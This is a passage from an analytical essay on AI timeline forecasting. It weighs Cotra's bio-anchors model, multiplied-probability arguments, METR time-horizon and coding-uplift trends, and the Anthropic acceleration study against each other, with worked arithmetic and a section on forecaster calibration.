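In his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander checks Cotra's inputs against five years of data from Epoch AI. Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, though she didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her biggest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient a year. Their efficiency actually rose by about 200% a year, tripling annually.

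The time needed to close a gap follows from a short formula:

*years = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)*

From GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's anchors is about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6 times a year, each year covers 0.56 of an order of magnitude and the crossing takes 22 years. At 10.7 times a year it takes 12. Counting from 2020, the date moves from 2042 to 2032. Correcting one input at a time shows which error mattered:

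| Growth in computing power | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (as assumed) | 1.3 (as assumed) | 22 |
| 3.6 (observed) | 1.3 (as assumed) | 18 |
| 2.8 (as assumed) | 3.0 (observed) | 13 |
| 3.6 (observed) | 3.0 (observed) | 12 |

The anchors, which most of the critics attacked, affect the date less than the growth rate does. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the chosen anchor, the date is five years later at the assumed growth rate and only three years later at the observed one.

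Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, where the efficiency of matching a 2012 system rose by about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't aim at it directly as they can at a narrow benchmark. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching a 2012 system had become an easy task, unlike improving the best language models. Christiano had found the same pattern in chess. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

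Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Davidson's 2023 successor to her model, which lets AI speed up its own development, gave 2043. John Crox's 2025 update of that model gives 2030. About half of the change comes from faster growth, and the rest from a lower estimate of how much computation full automation needs.

Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right about the direction. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would look for better ones if they didn't. So far, the first has been the case. Platt's Law also no longer holds, at least for this family of models, because Crox's date was only five years away when he published it.

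The growth rates are measurements, but the claim that Cotra's date was wrong is still a forecast. AGI in the early 2030s would be consistent with her distribution, which gave it a chance of somewhat more than 10%. The evidence is strongest against the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The computing power needed to develop a given model falls by a factor of three each year, so Grok-3's training was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is already above Cotra's figure for a lifetime, and Grok-3 did not transform the world. If computing power in 2020 terms grows 10.7 times a year, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor in 2031.

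### Single numbers where there should be ranges

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model before most of this was known. He had two more years of data than Cotra, and correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident, because it used a single fixed rate for quantities such as the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms, instead of a distribution that changes over time.

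The twelve-order gap illustrates the effect. Suppose computing power grows 2.8 times a year, and a forecaster in 2020 thinks algorithms equally likely to improve by a factor of 1.3, 2 or 3 a year. The crossing then takes 22, 16 or 13 years. Entering only the 1.3 gives no chance of reaching the target within fifteen years, while entering all three gives a one-in-three chance. Cotra's model used wide distributions for the anchors but single figures for the rates, so the uncertainty it expressed was about the less important half of the calculation. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median, and thinks a formal test of each input might have exposed the problem.

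The same criticism applies to the corrected rate. At Cotra's 2020 price, GPT-3's training would have cost about $1 million. Growing 3.6 times a year for 12 years multiplies the computing power used by about five million. If the price of computing power halves every 2.5 years, the final training run costs about $170 billion. Somebody may pay that, but growth could easily slow down first, and the "12 years" estimate holds only if it doesn't.

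### Multiplying the conditions

Cotra's method limits the date by finding one route that should be enough. It is also possible to limit the probability, by listing everything that has to happen and multiplying the chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and took this to require that it already be in use on a large scale. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met:

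| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
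| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The arithmetic is valid, and the authors admit that any product of ten probabilities is "almost fated" to be low. The ten figures would have to average 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%.

One objection is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying the probabilities allows for this if each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, but people find such probabilities hard to judge. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each of five technical steps has an 80% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 20% chance. Each step taken alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five together gives 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is 16%, because each success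 is evidence that the problem is easy. The correct conditional probabilities rise from 50% for the first step to 68% for the second and 80% for the fifth. A forecaster who doesn't raise them enough will get too low a product.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised this objection themselves and denied making the mistake. They had assumed, for example, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do now and would face more danger of war and regulation. If they did use unconditional figures, though, their list would allow any answer up to 16%, its smallest entry, which is the only upper bound that holds however the steps are related.

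Another objection is that the list leaves out alternative routes. If either of two independent methods would complete a step, and each has a 40% chance of working, the step has a 64% chance. The authors replied that they had kept their steps general enough to cover different methods. That reply works for "researchers invent the algorithms" but is less convincing for robots and factories, since a very capable AI that is still too expensive for most jobs might be worth its price for designing better chips and robots.

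The 16% for running costs lowers the final estimate the most, and it depends on a biological anchor. The authors estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's starting figure. They judge today's hardware to be five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain and expect improvements to close two of the five. AGI would then have to run on a thousandth of a brain's computation. They are 80% sure that the computation AGI needs is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction, and a bell curve of that width gives a 17% chance that a thousandth would be enough. Replacing their brain estimate with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second raises that chance to about 74% and the final estimate from 0.4% to 1.8%.

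Several of the steps look easier at the end of 2026 than they did in 2023. Recent proofs by AI should raise the 60% estimate for algorithms, although people still dispute whether present methods are enough for AGI. Learning was a concern because many skills take people years of trial and error, but training on problems with checkable answers now gives models some of that practice quickly. The supply of chips is also growing quickly, as Epoch AI expects about thirty notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. About a sixth of the period has passed without any of the five possible derailments stopping progress. If those risks are spread evenly over the years, the chance of avoiding all of them has risen from 38% to 44%.

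Suppose someone now gives the first three steps 90%, 70% and 50%, and the robots and the chips 60% each. With the 44%, the product is 5%. Removing the two steps that require cheap robots and mass deployment raises it to 14%. AI that surpasses the best humans at cognitive work needs neither, so even a reader who accepts the whole chain could expect that kind of AI well before 2043.

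## Bounds from trends in what AI can do

Cotra's method dates AI by the computation that goes into it. Forecasters can also measure what AI systems do, plot the results over time and extend the line. To get a date from the line, they need to know how fast it will keep rising and how high it must be when the milestone arrives. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 provide a good deal of evidence about the recent rate but much less about the required height.

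### The length of task AI can finish

The best-known measure is the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at METR, defined it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 new, shorter ones, so that they could rate models on the same tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself works on it.

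METR estimated early on that the horizon doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. Growth has been faster since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

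The measured rate depends partly on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, although none of the models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. For a milestone that needs a horizon fifty times today's, the two rates give dates nearly four months apart.

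Two other gaps matter more, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives both as reasons for looking beyond time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

There are reasons to expect the length of tasks AI can complete to double faster in future, and reasons to expect it to double more slowly. Someone who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one, so later doublings may need less new skill than earlier ones. But *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been putting a rising share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that share is large,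 it can't keep rising so quickly.

The table starts from a horizon of one working week and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months, and gives the number of months until the horizon reaches various lengths:

| Horizon needed | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% slower than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| One year | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| Three years | 19 | 26 | 36 |
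| Thirty years | 24 | 38 | 62 |

The month-long horizon is so close that the shape of growth hardly affects when it is reached, but for the thirty-year horizon the shape makes a difference of more than three years. In the first column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 36 months, so even a forecaster who thinks no finite horizon is enough would get a date before the end of 2029.

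Forecasters have to guess both the time horizon required (the row) and how fast horizons grow (the column). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These changes and the new measurements moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He required an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the stricter test adds about eight months to every figure in the steady column.

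### Checkable tasks and real work

Most of METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the trend may overstate progress on others. In November 2026 METR added some tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

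The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizon extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how AI does on their researchers' tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work grows as fast as METR's, it is about 18 months behind, and forecasters need only move their dates later by that much. Naam thinks it grows much more slowly. At OpenAI it rose far less between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. That is only four months of data from one company, and its researchers may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved. But if Naam is right, the delay grows with time, and forecasters can't use METR's trend to date the automation of real research.

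### Coding uplift

In April the AI Futures Project still called the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. By August it preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that this excess doubles at a steady rate:

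*months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))*

Kokotajlo's median inputs in the August update were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
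|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift now of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift needed of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the median requirement from the project's full model. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, whereas with time horizons the choice of target could move the date by years. The uncertainty is now mostly about the present excess, because there is some evidence for both 0.04 and 3, which are more than six doublings apart.

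The low figure comes from a METR study that found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these were too low, because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The high figure is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 is between the two, and covers all the labour in AI research rather than coding alone.

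Staff surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. The uplift that Anthropic's employees reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling every two months. Correcting for the fact that the company's Mythos model was well above the long-term trend gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

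The August update accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration is growing. That is right if they always inflate the excess by the same factor. But if the first survey was accurate and the last inflated the excess fivefold, the true uplift rose only from 1.25 to 1.6 and the doubling time was 5.5 months. METR (2026) gives reason to worry about this. Reviewing a risk report by Anthropic in May, it thought that a staff survey cited there was weak evidence about risk. It objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noted from its own research that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

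Experiments could replace the surveys. In a pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same model-training program. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared one AI with another, so it can't supply the "uplift now" that the formula needs, and it used a single task with a measurable result. Repeating the test with each new model could still show whether uplift is compounding.

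### Revenue, and whether three methods are better than one

The August update's third method extrapolates revenue, assuming that AI companies earn more as their models become more capable. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The project expects revenue growth to slow, and mostly used five- to sevenfold growth a year.

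Suppose an automated coder would arrive when revenue reaches thirty times today's level. At those rates, that is 25 or 21 months away, and doubling the guess to sixty adds four or five months, so the method doesn't depend too heavily on the target. But revenue can change for reasons that have little to do with AI's ability, such as companies devoting more of their chips to serving customers or changing their profit margins. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have accelerated as Anthropic's share rose even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

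Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him roughly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

How much more confident he should be depends on whether the methods would go wrong together. If three estimates have independent errors, averaging them is worth three times as much as having one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the three are worth only 1.25 independent estimates. (The formula is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.7).)

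The three methods' errors are probably well correlated. One person chose all the inputs, and each method fed into the same model, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power. All three also track the same few companies' products, so if those products stopped improving, horizons, uplift and revenue growth would all fall short of expectations together. The team admits that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his inputs. The methods' agreement is good evidence that no single method contains a gross error, but little evidence about whether the shared trend will last.

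### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. On 5 November METR published the first detailed outside study of how much AI is speeding up research at a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

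METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

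METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it did so to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing. Even people who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

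Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got a verdict without the evidence, and gives an example of what can get lost. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated from that version that one indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public wording and "roughly two" both fit that figure but leave very different impressions, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

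Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be genuine, and METR's freedom to disclose that they happened is a real safeguard. But readers still have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, even though forecasts depend on it. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, it has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. If it accounts for half of the doubling, the factor is 1.41. If the total acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2 and AI's share is still 80%, the factor is 1.31.

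### The November forecast

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. However, the team's summer estimate was that progress had been running at about 75% of the scenario's pace. They stress that speeding up progress by 1.7 requires much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If progress rose with the square root of research labour, for instance, speeding it up by 1.7 would take nearly three times as much labour.

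On 10 November they published the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Their medians for a superhuman AI researcher fell between May and November 2027. They combined several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
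| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, its judgment about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date needs the most caution. Even under Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 had reached 1.7 by November, so the filter discards almost all of the model's runs. The surviving runs may be the accurate ones, or the model may have the wrong structure, in which case no run deserves much trust. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but could not reach a firm conclusion. Adding a second condition, an acceleration of 1.2 in May, made the dates later because it implies that acceleration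 is growing more slowly than in most of the surviving runs.

These methods are no more independent than the August ones, since most of them rely on METR's report, Anthropic's own data or both. The project's dates have also moved back and forth. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published the December before, had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Good forecasters change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but swings of that size suggest the next surprise could move the date by years again, in either direction.

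### From AI research to everything else

The November update's 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 also depends on a second step, from automating AI research to matching experts in every field. Someone who gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and a 40% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the same date must think that, if the first arrives by then, there is a two-thirds chance that the second does too.

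Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier written an explainer largely supporting METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report has no bearing on whether automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field. People with long timelines, he points out, often accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They doubt that the rest would follow quickly, because someone still has to collect data in all the fields outside AI. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds.

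This is his best point, and it holds even if METR's figures are exactly right. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. If the second step has an 80% chance of taking less than two years, the chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2030 is at least 56%. If the second step has only a 20% chance of being that quick, that minimum falls to 14%.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Under a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helped no more than before. Dividing METR's factor of 2 by 1.24 leaves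 1.6 for everything else, and dividing the all-developer figure of 1.4 leaves only 1.13. Some of the speed-up from extra experiments could still be attributed to AI if the company runs them because AI has made its researchers faster. But the distinction matters for extrapolation because a company can't keep doubling the growth of its computing budget.

Tadepalli also questions the uplift that Anthropic's staff report, which reached a factor of 12 in informal emoji polls in October. He had once used a more cautious factor of 7 to explain METR's result, but then worked out that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The 98% fits the assumption that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that a sevenfold gain in speed is worth 49 times as many people. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers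 would reject the trade.

OpenAI did ask its researchers about such a trade. The median answer was that having the latest AI rather than GPT-5.2, a model from the previous year, was worth giving up 40% of the team or 30% of its computing power. By the same reasoning, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this would accelerate overall progress by only 10–12%, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. The OpenAI question understates total uplift because it measures the gain over an older AI rather than over no AI. But it is quite suitable for measuring what has changed since late 2025, which is what METR was trying to explain.

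Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up. Six months earlier its public models were well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but its new Gemini models compete with the best. If better internal AI already determined which company leads, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

Early in 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, but by November he expected it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He changed his mind mostly because of mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem within about three years. Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. He thinks this matters less in AI research,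 because companies there mainly want methods that measurably improve their models. An AI could find many of those methods without any new theory, by trying a huge number of ideas and combining results from neighbouring fields.

The comparison with mathematics supports an early date for automated AI research better than it supports the second step, to top-expert-dominating AI. A computer can often check whether a training method lowers the cost of a model, but checking results is slower and less certain in many of the fields where top-expert-dominating AI would have to excel. Owen and Bye's poor results with invented techniques also suggest that being able to check success doesn't guarantee good ideas, even within machine learning.

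### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Two weeks later Patel brought Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil together on his podcast. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is among the best-informed people with long timelines, and his median for full automation is 2040. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the two disagree mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

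They differ mainly over the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed while AI finds ever more efficient ways of using them. Better AI speeds up research, which makes AI better still, and the loop continues through many factors of ten before it runs out. Erdil describes the result as something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, and gives it a 10–20% chance within three years.

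On Erdil's view, we should look for research that speeds up without a matching increase in resources. METR's report is only a partial test of that, because it found that training compute was still growing, though not unusually fast. Tadepalli's point about experiments raises a further doubt. A twofold speed-up while inputs are growing doesn't show that a loop could sustain itself once they stopped growing.

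Kokotajlo gives more weight to how close companies are to automating research. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027, but could slip to 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate a great deal after that, though he isn't certain. He also expects today's weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly, including AI's need for far more data than a person needs to learn the same thing. This in effect answers Tadepalli, because an AI that learns as efficiently as people do would not need a huge new collection of data for every profession. But it assumes that the feedback loop is strong, which Erdil disputes.

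By the end of 2027, listeners will have some evidence about whether to trust Kokotajlo or Erdil. Suppose a listener trusts them equally, and that Kokotajlo gives a 52% chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 and Erdil gives 15% (an invented figure). If it happens, the listener's trust in Kokotajlo's view should rise from 50% to 78%. If it doesn't, that trust should fall only to 36%, because Kokotajlo thought a later date nearly as likely. Erdil's predictions for 2027 will help less. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, but neither would much surprise Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence within the year.

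Kokotajlo and Erdil both acknowledge that the gap between their views is smaller than their medians suggest. Someone who starts at Erdil's 20% would move to 50% after seeing evidence four times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's.

### What the trends can bound

The uplift method gives the clearest range for the automated coder. With the fastest value of each input discussed above (an uplift of 4 now, a doubling time of 3.5 months and a target of 20), the method puts its arrival in May 2027, nine months after August 2026. The slowest values (1.04, 5 months and 32) put it in August 2030, after four years. If each doubling also took 10% longer than the one before, the slow estimate would move to late 2032.

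Both bounds are soft, the early one more so. The filtered model's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a higher level, is already earlier than May 2027. The failures on judgment tasks make arrival in the next few months unlikely, but abilities are doubling every few months, so a lower bound much later than that is hard to justify. The late bound depends on uplift continuing to grow, on staff surveys giving roughly the right rate, and on nobody stopping the work. If Naam is right that progress is much slower on real tasks than on benchmarks, the coder could arrive well after 2032.

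The trends provide no upper bound on the date of top-expert-dominating AI. An upper bound for the automated coder does not carry over to a higher level, and no one has a long series of measurements for work whose quality is hard to check. Anyone setting an upper bound has to use theory to argue for the step from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, as Kokotajlo does.

The trends count against a forecast that leaves almost no probability before 2030. In 2020, someone could defend such a forecast by pointing out that AI did hardly any research. To defend it now, they would need to be nearly certain either that uplift will soon stop growing or that automated research will not spread to other fields. Erdil doubts the feedback loop more than most people who follow the subject closely, yet even he gives a one-in-five chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before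 2029.

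## Calibration and the record of AI forecasters

Every method of dating superhuman AI depends on a judgment, such as what time horizon an automated coder needs or how far to trust a biological anchor. One way to decide whose judgment to trust is to check how earlier forecasts about AI turned out. In recent years most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but many older forecasts, and some recent ones by company leaders, gave dates that were too early.

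### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose 30 out of 100 events come true. A forecaster who gave each event 30% would be perfectly calibrated but would not have identified which events were more likely. Their forecasts lack sharpness, which is how far probabilities move from the base rate towards 0% or 100%.

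The Brier score measures both qualities together. For each question it is:

*(probability given − outcome)²*

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. Here are three ways of forecasting the same 100 events:

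| Forecasts | What happens | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for all 100 | 30 come true | 0.21 |
| 90% for 20 of them, 15% for the other 80 | 18 of the 20 and 12 of the 80 come true | 0.12 |
| 100% for the same 20, 0% for the other 80 | The same | 0.14 |

The third forecaster is the sharpest but is badly calibrated, because 14 of their certain forecasts turn out wrong. Yet this forecaster scores better than the first, who is perfectly calibrated. But exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%.

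Forecasters usually give intervals for quantities and dates. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true answer nine times out of ten. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine-learning security, asked people for 90% intervals on questions about the future of AI, and their intervals were far too narrow.

If a group's 90% intervals contain the answer only 60% of the time, and its errors follow a bell curve, it should make the intervals almost twice as wide. On a logarithmic scale, which suits waiting times, doubling the width turns "two to eight years" into "one to sixteen years". The median stays at four years, so a group that finds its intervals are too narrow has reason to move both ends outwards but not to move the central date.

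### An event that happens once

Nobody can be calibrated on the arrival of superhuman AI itself, because AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive only once. Its arrival in a year to which someone gave a 15% chance wouldn't show whether 15% was right.

A single arrival can still be evidence for one forecaster over another. If one gave the year it happened a 2% chance and the other gave it 15%, the arrival favours the second by 7.5 to 1. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now give the second an 88% chance of having the better model. A reader who had thought the first ten times as likely as the second to have the better model should still favour the first, but only by 57% to 43%.

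A year in which superhuman AI does not arrive is much weaker evidence. The first forecaster gave that outcome 98% and the second 85%, which favours the first by only 1.15 to 1. If both repeat the same figures every year, it takes five such years to reach 2 to 1. Forecasters who expect superhuman AI early therefore lose credibility slowly, while those who expect it late can lose theirs in a single year. Until it arrives, the record will slightly favour those who expect it late, even if they are wrong.

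A real question of this kind is waiting to be settled. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom does so, the experts gain by nine to one. If not, the superforecasters gain by only 1.09 to 1. (Only five domain experts answered the question, so it tests a handful of people.)

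Forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive can hardly be scored yet, so people look at forecasts of smaller outcomes that are already known, such as benchmark results and revenue.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

The same tournament had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts in the risks under discussion. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Several were about AI, and for four of these the institute reports the probability that each group had given to what happened:

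| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four probably reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1.

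Neither group was too pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though there was no evidence that it beat the extended trend.

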